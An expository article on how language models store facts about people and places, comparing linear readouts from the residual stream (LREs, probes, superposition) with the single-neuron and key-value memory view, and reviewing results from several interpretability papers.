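# How language models hold facts about people and places: linear structure in the residual stream or single neurons

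## Neurons, directions and what it means to store a fact

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and in doing so it learns many facts about people and places. Given "Barack Obama was born in", a capable model assigns a high probability to "Hawaii" or "Honolulu". These facts are somewhere in the model's billions of weights, but interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, disagree about the form they take. Some hold that a fact such as a person's nationality lies along a direction in the vectors the model builds, where a simple linear map can read it. Others look for facts in single neurons, or in "sparse learned features", which are directions that a second network finds in the first one's vectors. Part of this disagreement is about evidence, but a surprising amount of it arises because "stored" can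 mean several things.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet).

### What happens at the name

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it might cut "Barack Obama was born in" into five tokens, one per word. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and as many as tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.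 After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

Each layer adds to the residual stream in two ways. Its attention heads move information between positions by reading the stream at an earlier token and writing to it at a later one. Its feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time, adding a vector that it computes from the one already there.

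The model needs very little of this machinery at "Barack". Elhage and colleagues point out that even a model with no layers can learn that "Obama" often comes next. At "Obama", attention can bring in "Barack" from the previous position, so that the MLPs respond to the whole name and not just the surname. The MLPs then add the person's attributes to the vector, which Hernandez and colleagues call enrichment. On their account, the vector for Miles Davis comes to encode that he played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois, and about halfway through the layers it holds what the model needs to answer a question about him. At "in", attention heads copy information relevant to birthplace from the position of "Obama".

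In models of this type, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the words "was born in" cannot affect the vector at "Obama" that precedes them. If that vector is to supply the birthplace, it must already contain it before the model processes those words. The same is true of nationality, office held, and any other fact that the next few words might make relevant. This is why many experiments examine the subject vector, which is the vector at the last token of a name, and why it matters how many facts one vector can hold.

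The MLP's basic unit is the neuron. Each neuron has an input vector *w*, a constant *b* and an output vector *v*. Given the stream vector *x*, it computes an activation

*a* = φ(*w*·*x* + *b*)

and adds *a* times *v* to the stream. The dot product *w*·*x* (multiply matching coordinates, add up the results) is large when *x* points the way *w* does. The function φ is nonlinear; a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. So a neuron is a detector for some pattern, paired with a fixed vector that it writes when the pattern is there, and the MLP's output is the sum of what all its neurons write. Işık (2026), in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, illustrates this with made-up neurons that respond to "Michael", to "Jordan" and to the two together. Their output vectors add up to "plays basketball".

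### Nationality and office in two dimensions

In a residual stream with only two coordinates, the direction (1, 1) could stand for nationality, with American positive and French negative, and (1, −1) could stand for office, with president positive and non-president negative. A person's vector would be the sum of the two contributions, so an American president would be (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

| Person | Vector | Sum of coordinates | First minus second |
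|---|---|---|---|
| American president | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| American, not president | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| French president | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| French, not president | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

Neither coordinate alone gives nationality. The first is 0 for both the American non-president and the French president, and the second is 0 for both the American president and the French non-president. The sum of the coordinates gives nationality, and their difference shows whether the person is president.

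The first coordinate averages 1 for the Americans and −1 for the French, but it also averages 1 for presidents and −1 for everyone else. Someone who inspected one coordinate at a time could easily mistake it for a rough nationality coordinate. Setting it to zero moves the American president to (0, 0), which erases both his nationality and his office, but leaves the American non-president where he was.

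Taking the sum is a *linear readout*. A linear readout is a matrix, with or without an added constant vector, that turns a subject vector into a prediction of an attribute. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. For example, a probe trained on people whose nationality is known can predict the nationality of others. An attribute like nationality has dozens of possible values, so its readout will generally need several directions. All combinations of those directions form a *subspace*. Attention heads also work in subspaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions according to Elhage and colleagues, so two heads can write into the same stream without interfering with each other.

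A vector can contain information that a linear probe can't extract. For example, we might want to know which of the four people are "either an American president or a French non-president". The two who fit are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the two who don't are at (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both pairs have the origin as their midpoint, so no straight line can separate them. A nonlinear rule that checks whether the first coordinate is larger in absolute value than the second classifies all four correctly. So when a linear probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a different form.

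Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third attribute has to overlap with the others. *Superposition* is the storage of several items as a sum of vectors in one shared space, possibly more items than the space has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in small networks trained on artificial data. Suppose three attributes, each either present or absent, have directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is present, a readout along its direction gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −½, which ReLU turns into 0. If two are present, the readout for each of them is ½, which is weaker but still correct. If all three are present, the vectors cancel, and the result is the same as for none. The method therefore works as long as few attributes are present at a time. This matches the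 paper's conclusion that sparse features can outnumber dimensions, but they interfere with one another, and something nonlinear has to filter out the interference.

Directions need to overlap much less in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But trained models do not seem to spread their directions out as far as they could. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured 28 scales such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly in the tables of token vectors that models start from, and found that the directions of related scales overlap. Pushing a word along one scale shifted the model's reported associations on the others in proportion to the overlap. These are word associations, read before any layer has acted, so they do not test facts about people.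 Still, they are a reason to doubt that the directions for nationality and, say, native language would be perpendicular.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the packing. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A *sparse learned feature* is one of these directions together with its activation.

### Coordinates of the stream and coordinates of the neurons

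Neurons are units in the model's MLP layers, distinct from the entries of the stream vector, though people sometimes call those entries "neurons" too. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream.

The more important difference is that the stream can be rotated without changing the function the model computes. Every layer reads from and writes to the stream through matrices, which can be adjusted to compensate exactly for the new numbers in every coordinate. In theory, then, no coordinate of the stream is special, or in the field's terms, the stream has no privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a model with 200 million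 parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions, after simplifying the model's normalisation step, which otherwise depends slightly on the choice of axes. A random rotation changed the model's prediction error far less than starting the training from a different random seed does.

Yet the same group found that trained models treat some coordinates specially. In a typical layer of their original model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values that a randomly oriented vector would almost never show. After ruling out other causes, they provisionally attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes used to write the weights. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates that dependence in a matrix-fitting experiment. Rotating the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third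 of its size, while plain gradient descent gave the same answer to within rounding error. Neither result suggests that the special coordinates stand for anything like nationality. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with random rotations built into the stream, the outliers there disappeared and performance stayed essentially the same.

For neurons the axes matter by construction, because φ acts on each neuron's value separately. Suppose two neurons receive the four people's coordinates exactly as they stand in the table, and apply ReLU. The French president (0, −2) and the French non-president (−2, 0) both become (0, 0), so the information about their offices is lost. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees before ReLU is applied, one neuron receives nationality and the other office, and all four people stay distinct. The same rotation made no difference to the residual stream, but here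 it preserves information that ReLU would otherwise remove. That gives training a possible reason to line up useful distinctions with individual neurons. Superposition works against this alignment, since a layer with more distinctions than neurons cannot give each distinction its own neuron.

A neuron can also respond cleanly to something that has no direction of its own in the stream. A neuron with the input vector (1, 0) and the constant −1 has an activation of 1 for the American president and 0 for the other three. This makes it an "American president" neuron, even though nationality and office are two separate directions in the vector it reads.

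### Three questions inside "stored linearly"

Between runs, a fact can persist only in the weights, because the activation vectors are discarded when each run ends. While the model processes a particular sentence, the fact appears in the activations, and one can ask at which position and after which layer. One can also ask whether the fact can be read there by a linear readout, from a single coordinate, or only by a more complicated method.

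Where a fact is stored in the weights, where it appears in the residual stream and how it can be read out are separate questions, and answering one leaves much about the others open. Suppose a single neuron detects "Barack Obama" and writes (2, 0) to the stream. His nationality and office are then stored in that neuron's output vector, appear in the stream at "Obama", and can be read from the sum and difference of the coordinates. The single-neuron and linear accounts are both correct in this case. Now replace that neuron with a hundred others that also respond to the name and write (0.02, 0) each. No single neuron holds the fact, but the subject vector is the same as before, so every linear probe gives the same result and a successful probe can't distinguish the two models. Similarly, finding a neuron that matters a great deal for Obama's nationality does not show that nationality lacks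 a direction in the stream.

The linear view is usually stated as the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns the form of activations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a layer as representing a set of features by a weighted sum of associated vectors. This description does not specify which model weights produced the sum or whether later layers use it. The term is ambiguous even when limited to activations. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch counts at least three distinct things that researchers have studied under that name.

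### The family-tree network

The argument is much older than language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called the use of one computing element per entity a "local representation" and contrasted it with representing each entity as a pattern over many elements. In the same year, a very small network developed what looks like a nationality neuron.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on facts from two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and a relation, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to switch on the output units for the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not encode any similarity between people. Information about the person then had to pass through six hidden units.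 The trees contained 104 facts, of which Hinton used 100 for training and four for testing. The network got all four right in one run and three in another.

The weights into the six hidden units showed what the network had learned. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the same experiment and reports that unit 1 is "primarily concerned" with whether a person is English or Italian. That difference has little effect on most of the other five units. Unit 2 encodes a person's generation, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. The training facts never state anyone's nationality. The English and the Italians differ only in that nobody in one family tree is related to anybody in the other.

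The original papers support a narrower claim than the one sometimes attributed to them, that networks keep facts in single neurons. Hinton writes of "at least one unit", and the evidence is a diagram of weights. That unit encodes a category that divides all 24 people, not a fact about one person, and each person is still represented by a pattern over six units. None of the six encodes sex. Hinton thought this was probably because words like "aunt" already fix the sex of the answer, so which attributes get a unit depends on what helps with the task. He also made all the weights decay slightly at every step to make them easier to interpret. He noted that this sometimes led two units to share one job, with half-sized weights each, so even in this tiny network, one unit per attribute was only a tendency.

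Fourteen years later the same trees gave the linear view its first clear model. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, represented each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying Colin's vector by the "aunt" matrix should land near the vectors of his aunts. Simply minimising the distance to the right answer fails, because all the vectors or matrices can shrink to zero. So they treated the product *Ra* as a noisy version of some person's vector, and maximised the probability that this person was the correct one, *b*:

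exp(−‖*Ra* − *b*‖²) / Σ exp(−‖*Ra* − *v*‖²)

where the sum runs over the vectors *v* of all the people. This rewards closeness to the right answer and distance from the wrong ones.

With three-dimensional vectors, the method completed all the facts in the trees (112 by the paper's count). It did so even when twelve were held back from training, including all those about who Colin's aunts are. Hinton's earlier network typically made one or two errors with only four held back. The vectors for the two nationalities lay on opposite sides of the origin, separated by a plane. A two-dimensional version, with six relations that ignore sex, got 14 of the 112 facts wrong, but its first coordinate gave generation and the sign of its second gave nationality.

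Although that second coordinate resembles unit 1, nothing in the method favours it. The formula depends only on distances, so rotating every vector and adjusting the matrices to match would give an equally good solution with nationality along a diagonal. Nationality is a direction here, and it is a matter of chance whether that direction lies along an axis.

Paccanaro and Hinton explain in *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* that most of the method's mistakes came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes every man his own brother. They attribute this to the lack of any explicit mechanism for binding variables. The neat geometry was unsurprising, because the training objective rewarded vectors that matrices could map onto one another. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require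 such vectors, so it was far from obvious that Hernandez and colleagues would find maps of this kind inside them.

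## The view that linear maps can read many facts from a name's vector

If a name's vector already holds many attributes and the later layers only select one, a linear map might be able to make the same selection. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how facts move through two models, GPT-2 (the version with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those that the model completed correctly.

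### From the name to the answer

Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens across a band of neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. It fell by up to 60% when they blocked the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. So the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does. In GPT-2, nearly all of the subject information came from the last token of the name. Blocking that token typically cut the probability by at least half, while blocking all the name's other tokens usually didn't lower it.

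The 60% drop is somewhat inflated because these models depend heavily on the first token in the text, which is often part of the name. When the experimenters left the first position alone, the drop was at most 40%, but the order of events stayed the same.

The logit lens shows what the subject vector contains by putting it through the model's final scoring matrix. For the Canadian ice hockey player Mark Messier, the highest-scoring tokens at layer 17 of GPT-J include "hockey", "NHL" and "Canadian". The attributes rate measures this across many subjects. It is the share of a subject's top 50 tokens that appear among roughly 1,100 less common tokens from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject. At the last token of the name, the rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the name's token vectors before any layer has acted scores only about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J.

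The attributes rate measures whether tokens are associated with a subject, which is a looser test than whether they express facts about it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 include "Indonesia", "government" and "Palace", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Most of this enrichment comes from the MLPs. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the name's last token lowered the attributes rate in GPT-2 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but finds that in Qwen-based models factual associations are concentrated more in attention.

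The last step is extraction. Geva and colleagues took the vector that each attention layer adds at the last position and checked whether its top token was the model's final answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 77% in GPT-J. The figures for the MLPs were 31% and 41%. In GPT-2's subject vector, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens. So attention raises one attribute above hundreds of others rather than just copying the most prominent word at the name. Extraction also depends on the enriched vector. When Geva and colleagues gave attention the subject's vectors from early layers instead, extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

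This account gives some reason to expect linearity. Once an attention head has set the weight for each earlier position, it multiplies the vector at that position by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted result to the stream. Apart from normalisation, that step is linear in the vector it reads. Some of these matrices resemble lists of nationalities. In one head of GPT-2, the strongest pairings link "Sven" with "Swedish", "Hiro" with "Japanese" and "oglu" with "Turkish". Geva and colleagues found a head whose matrix links part of the subject's name to the answer in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. But the head that links "Sven" with "Swedish" also links it with "Norwegian" and "Danish", so its matrix encodes a guess from the form of the name rather than a particular person's nationality.

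### A matrix from the model's own derivatives

Hernandez and colleagues asked whether the whole route from the subject vector to the answer, through all the remaining layers, behaves like one matrix and one constant vector. Let *s* be the vector at "Davis" in some middle layer when the model reads "Miles Davis plays the". Let *o* be the final-layer vector at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". If the rest of the text *c* stays fixed, *o* depends only on *s*:

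*o* = *F*(*s*, *c*)

*F* passes through many nonlinear layers. But close to any particular point *s*₀, a smooth function is nearly linear, and its first-order Taylor expansion is

*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀, *c*) + *W*(*s* − *s*₀)

Here *W* is the Jacobian, the table of all the derivatives of *F* at *s*₀. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which coordinate *i* of the output changes when coordinate *j* of the subject vector changes. Multiplying out gives

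*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*, where *b* = *F*(*s*₀, *c*) − *Ws*₀

This is the linear relational embedding (LRE) for "plays the instrument". Hernandez and colleagues took the name from Paccanaro and Hinton but did not train anything. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so *W* has nearly 17 million entries, too many to determine by fitting a handful of correct answers. Differentiating the model gives every entry from a single example.

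A Taylor expansion is only guaranteed to work near the point where it is taken, and other musicians may be far from Miles Davis. If *F* really were linear, its Jacobian would be the same everywhere and this wouldn't matter. Hernandez and colleagues assumed something weaker, that the model's departures from linearity average out over subjects. They therefore computed the Jacobian *Jᵢ* at eight different subjects *sᵢ* and took the means:

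*W* = mean of *Jᵢ*

*b* = mean of [*F*(*sᵢ*, *cᵢ*) − *Jᵢsᵢ*]

In each of the eight runs, the other seven facts come before the prompt as examples, which makes the model more likely to answer with an instrument than with some other plausible word.

One more correction is needed. The model normalises the stream vector before each layer reads it, and again before it scores the next token, so changes in a vector's length are mostly lost along the way. The Jacobian can therefore point in the right direction and still get the size of a change wrong. To find out how wrong, Hernandez and colleagues followed the straight line from one subject vector to another, added up the true changes in the output, and compared the total with the prediction from *W*. The true change was about 2.5 times as large for the sport a person plays and 4.2 times as large for a country's capital. They therefore multiplied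 *W* by a constant β:

LRE(*s*) = β*Ws* + *b*

For GPT-J, they set β to 2.25 for every relation. Normalisation explains why the size could be wrong, but not why it would always be too small, so β is partly an empirical correction.

It is not obvious why a change of scale should affect which token comes first. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, write the map in a form that makes this clear. They apply β inside the constant as well, which gives

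mean of *F*(*sᵢ*) + β × mean of *Jᵢ*(*s* − *sᵢ*)

The first term, called the anchor, is the same for every subject. The second, which is multiplied by β, depends on how the subject differs from the eight reference subjects. If β is too small, the map predicts the same answer for nearly everyone. Suppose the anchor gives "trumpet" a score of 5 and "guitar" a score of 3, and a guitarist's vector contributes −1 to "trumpet" and +0.5 to "guitar". With β = 1, the totals are 4 and 3.5, so the map wrongly predicts "trumpet". With β = 2.25, they are 2.75 and about 4.1, so it predicts "guitar".

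Rohweder and colleagues also combined parts of different LREs in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the LRE for capitals gave 12 correct capitals. When they kept its anchor but replaced its subject term with the one from the LRE for largest cities, it still gave 12. The anchor alone gave none. So in this case the anchor determines which relation the map computes, and the matrix supplies information about the country that works about equally well for both relations. This differs somewhat from the natural picture of an LRE, in which each relation's matrix picks out that relation's attribute.

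### How well the maps match the model

Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts. Twenty-six are factual, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters, and the rest concern common sense, grammar and social stereotypes. For each relation, they built LREs from 24 random sets of eight examples and tested them on other subjects, using only facts that GPT-J got right. Their main score is *faithfulness*, the share of subjects for which the LRE and the full model give the same top token.

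The LREs were over 60% faithful for almost half of the relations. They scored 0.92 for a country's largest city, 0.88 for its capital and 0.76 for the sport a person plays. A few relations, such as a company's chief executive, scored below 0.1. GPT-2 and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model ranked the relations in a similar order. Rohweder and colleagues found almost the same extremes in OLMo-3-7B, with 0.875 for capitals and 0.075 for a person's father, compared with 0.88 and 0.07 in GPT-J. However, they chose the layer and β on the same subjects that they scored, which tends to inflate the scores.

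Simpler maps did worse, and each of them tests a different part of the account:

- An LRE that starts from the raw token vector of the name performed poorly, so the layers that enrich the name matter.
- The logit lens, which applies no map at all to the subject vector, also performed poorly. This fits the average rank of about 1,000 that Geva and colleagues found for the answer.
- Adding a constant vector without multiplying by a matrix (a pure translation) was not enough either. The well-known word-vector arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" is a translation of this kind.
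- A linear regression trained on the same eight examples did worse than the LRE, as one would expect with so many unknowns.

A map can score well on faithfulness without extracting anything from the subject vector if it and the model keep giving the same common answer. According to *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which fits similar maps to Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, such default answers can inflate the score. In Hernandez and colleagues' results, the LRE agreed with GPT-J 17% of the time on average even with β set to zero, which makes it ignore the subject completely. The average was 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25. So most, but not all, of the agreement comes from the subject vector.

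The word "faithfulness" also has two meanings in the literature. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as accuracy in predicting the correct object, whether or not the model would have given that object. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model got right, so the two definitions coincide in their tests. On unfiltered facts, the definitions can differ a lot.

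Both versions usually check only the first token of the answer. This does little harm for most relations, but many universities' names begin with "University". In Rohweder and colleagues' replication, the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map that produces the same word gets full credit without identifying any university.

### Why the maps fail in late layers

How well the LRE works also depends on the layer. For the sport a person plays, it works well from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, and then its faithfulness drops sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the vector changes its role at that point. The late layers have to predict the next word after the name, perhaps "plays", and may erase the person's attributes in the process. To test this, they removed the relation from the prompt, leaving lines like "LeBron James basketball", where the next word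 after the name is the sport itself. With these prompts, faithfulness kept improving in the late layers.

This test is less decisive than it looks because, in the shortened prompt, the model predicts the sport from the last token of the name. By the final layer, *s* and *o* are the same vector, so a linear map between them must succeed, whether or not the model erases attributes in ordinary sentences.

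An LRE could also fail in late layers without any erasure. Geva and colleagues' blocking experiments suggest that, before the final layers, attention has already carried the subject's information to the last position. After that, changing *s* has little effect on *o*, so the derivatives shrink and an LRE built from them fails, even if the sport is still in the vector. A probe could help distinguish the two explanations because it learns from correct answers and doesn't depend on what the model does next. If the model erases the attributes, the probe should fail in late layers too.

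### Facts the model knows but does not state

An LRE can be applied to any vector in the stream, a use that Hernandez and colleagues call the attribute lens. In one example, GPT-J is given the text "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was a United States senator who had earlier played professional basketball and studied at Princeton. The LREs for sports and universities both give high scores to his attributes, although the text mentions neither topic. This is the most direct illustration of the idea that different linear maps can read different facts from one vector.

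They then tested the lens on prompts designed to make the model state a falsehood. One type gives a false sentence twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then begins it a third time. The other gives the sentence once and adds an instruction to repeat it exactly. Each type had 11,891 prompts, all built from facts that GPT-J would otherwise have got right.

| Prompt | Truth is the model's top answer | Truth is the lens's top answer | Truth is in the lens's top three |
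|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | 2% | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 63% | 78% |

The lens was applied to the last mention of the subject, "England" in this example. In more than half of the cases, the subject vector still supported the true answer while the model was about to produce the false one. In the repeated-falsehood prompts, the true answer was also among the model's own top three tokens 41% of the time. The lens did far better, which suggests that the falsehood enters mostly at the last position, by copying from earlier in the text, and leaves the vector at the name largely intact.

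### Trained probes on newer models

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why subject vectors should be sums of attribute vectors. As part of this work, they probed five models released after GPT-J (2021): two Llama models, two Qwen models, and Phi-4. The smallest has half a billion parameters and the two largest have about 14 billion.

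Ravfogel and colleagues trained their linear map, or probe, on correct answers, whereas the LRE is derived from the model. Their probe also has a different target. The matrix that scores the next token has a row for every token, and the model gives the highest score to the token whose row best matches the final vector. They trained the probe to turn a subject vector directly into the row for the answer's first token, by maximising the cosine of the angle between the probe's output and that row. They used the cosine because squared error made the predicted vectors shrink towards zero. To score a probe, they compared its output with the rows of all the tokens in the vocabulary. No subject appeared in both the training and the test set.

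The facts came from Claude, a language model that the researchers told to skip any entity if it was unsure of even one attribute. This produced 4,610 entities in five categories, including 866 people with attributes such as country of birth, main language and occupation. The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a correct answer ranked first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third, and so on. At the best layer, averaged over the five models, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.69 for people, between 0.55 and 0.58 for companies, buildings and programming languages, and 0.44 for films. The probes ranked the correct answer first for 58–66% of the facts about people, depending on the model.

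For people, the score was already 0.44 at layer 0, before any layer had acted. The spelling of a name is a good clue to a person's sex, language and country, so part of the score probably comes from guesses based on the name. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore better evidence for enrichment than the final score.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a collection of Wikidata facts matched with Wikipedia text, to check that the results did not depend on Claude's choices. Here they used three of the models, averaged the vectors over all the tokens of the name, and kept only facts for which the answer's first token was among the model's top three predictions. At the best layer, the right token ranked first in 53–55% of cases. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right in 14–18%.

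The scores in all three models peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers and dipped only slightly at the end. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers erase the facts. It fits the alternative, that the facts remain but the model no longer reads them at that position. But these models differ from GPT-J, and nobody has yet compared the two methods directly, so the question is still open.

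A trained probe also shows less than an LRE does, because it only establishes that the information is present in a linear form. An LRE approximates the model's own computation, so its success is some evidence of how the model reaches its answer. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence in pretrained models is correlational. Hernandez and colleagues inverted their LREs to edit subject vectors, which gives some evidence about whether the model uses this information.

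### Names that span several tokens

All of this work assumes that one vector can represent a whole name, but most names have several tokens. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found that 87% of the names in a standard collection of news text had two or more tokens, with a median of three. To test how much of the name the last token's vector contains, they had the model write out the name from that vector alone. They inserted the vector at the model's input, followed by a second vector trained to act as an instruction to reproduce the name.

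The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. One of them, Phi-2, reproduced 93% when it could also copy from the original sentence. This suggests that the last token's vector often does not hold the complete name. The vector is still much more than a record of recent tokens, because the same method recovered random three-token sequences only 9% of the time. Success depended more on a name's frequency in the training data than on its number of tokens.

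In some failures, Phi-2 produced the name of a similar person. From the vector for the Italian footballer Roberto Mancini, it produced "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian footballer turned manager. For the South Korean footballer Kim Pan Keun, it produced "Lee Dong-kook", another South Korean footballer. In these cases the vector seems to have kept the nationality and occupation but lost the identity. This is roughly what one would expect if enrichment adds such attributes to the vector, though the model could also have taken the nationality from the form of the name.

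Morand and colleagues then trained linear maps from subject vectors to object vectors, using 50 examples per relation from Hernandez and colleagues' data. They could turn the resulting vector into a full name, so they could score the whole answer instead of its first token. The map named exactly the right country for a landmark in 74% of the test cases, while the LRE for the same relation had a faithfulness of only 0.36 in GPT-J. The models and the amounts of training data differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the methods alone. But it suggests that a low LRE score can understate how much a linear map could read.

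They also tried replacing the last token's vector with an average over the whole name. This made it easier to reproduce the name but harder to find the country, which supports using the last token to look for facts about the person or place, as most of these experiments do.

### Nationality, language and office

Few of these experiments measured nationality directly, and none measured the political office that a person held. The closest relations with published scores are these:

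| Relation | Study | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Ravfogel and colleagues | trained probe, three models | 0.54–0.57 |
| Languages a person speaks | Ravfogel and colleagues | trained probe, three models | 0.85–0.86 |
| Native language | Hernandez and colleagues | LRE, GPT-J | 0.65 |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | Hernandez and colleagues | LRE, GPT-J | 0.92 |
| Occupation | Hernandez and colleagues | LRE, GPT-J | 0.49 |
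| Year a president was elected | Hernandez and colleagues | LRE, GPT-J | 0.52 |

The probe scores measure accuracy and the LRE scores measure agreement with the model, so they can't be compared directly. Morand and colleagues also tested native language and report results similar to those for landmarks, but they show them only in a graph.

Only citizenship has been tested directly, and a linear map finds the right country for a little over half of the people whose citizenship the model knows. The baseline of 14–18% is an aggregate over all the relations in T-REx, so it doesn't show how often one would get citizenship right by always naming the most common country.

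This problem could be serious for native language. Rohweder and colleagues used a subset of 100 people from Hernandez and colleagues' data, and 69 of them were French speakers. If the full list is similar, answering "French" for everyone would do about as well as the LRE, which scored 0.65. The LRE may not be doing that, and Hernandez and colleagues report that their maps consistently beat random guessing. But the score alone is weak evidence that the map reads each person's language from the vector.

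Among the relations with very high scores, birthplace is the closest to nationality. It scores 0.92, but its subjects are only names, not particular people, and Hernandez and colleagues class it as a stereotype. Together with the head that links "Sven" to "Swedish", this makes it likely that at least some of the linear signal for nationality comes from what names usually indicate. Testing people whose names suggest the wrong country would be the best way to separate these associations from facts about individuals.

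The evidence is even thinner for political office. The score for occupation covers 31 occupations but not which office someone held. The score for presidents measures only whether the map gives the right year for someone already assumed to be a president. It is also based on about ten test subjects, and the layer that Hernandez and colleagues selected for it was the token embedding, before any enrichment. A proper test would have to score the whole answer, as Morand and colleagues did for countries. As with universities, a score based on the first token would not be enough, because "President of France" and "President of Brazil" begin with the same one.

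## The view that individual neurons hold the facts

Researchers can use a linear map to read nationality from a subject vector without knowing how many neurons put it there. The strongest version of the neuron view is that every fact has its own neuron, or a handful of them, which researchers could find, switch off and rewrite. If so, models would be much easier to inspect and correct than if thousands of neurons each contributed a little to every fact.

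### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Leaving out the constants, an MLP computes

MLP(*x*) = Σ φ(*wᵢ*·*x*) *vᵢ*

where *i* runs over the neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this is almost the formula for a key-value memory. Such a memory compares a query with a list of keys and returns a weighted sum of the matching values, with the most weight on the best matches. The standard version scales the weights so that they add up to one, which an MLP doesn't do. Otherwise the two are alike, with the input vector *wᵢ* as the key and the output vector *vᵢ* as the value. A neuron whose key matched "Barack Obama" and whose value favoured "American" would be an entry in a table of nationalities.

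To find out what the keys match in practice, Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten neurons at random from every layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, a neuron's passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

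Three passages out of 25 is a low threshold for identifying a pattern. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had one annotator judge 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B by the ten passages that activated each one most strongly. The annotator found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons. Both results concern patterns in text, which are very different from facts about particular people.

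The values resemble table entries less than the keys do. Geva, Schuster and colleagues applied the logit lens to each neuron's output vector and compared the top token with the word that came next in the passage that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, far above the chance rate of 0.0004%. So only a small minority of neurons work like entries of the form "after this pattern, predict that word".

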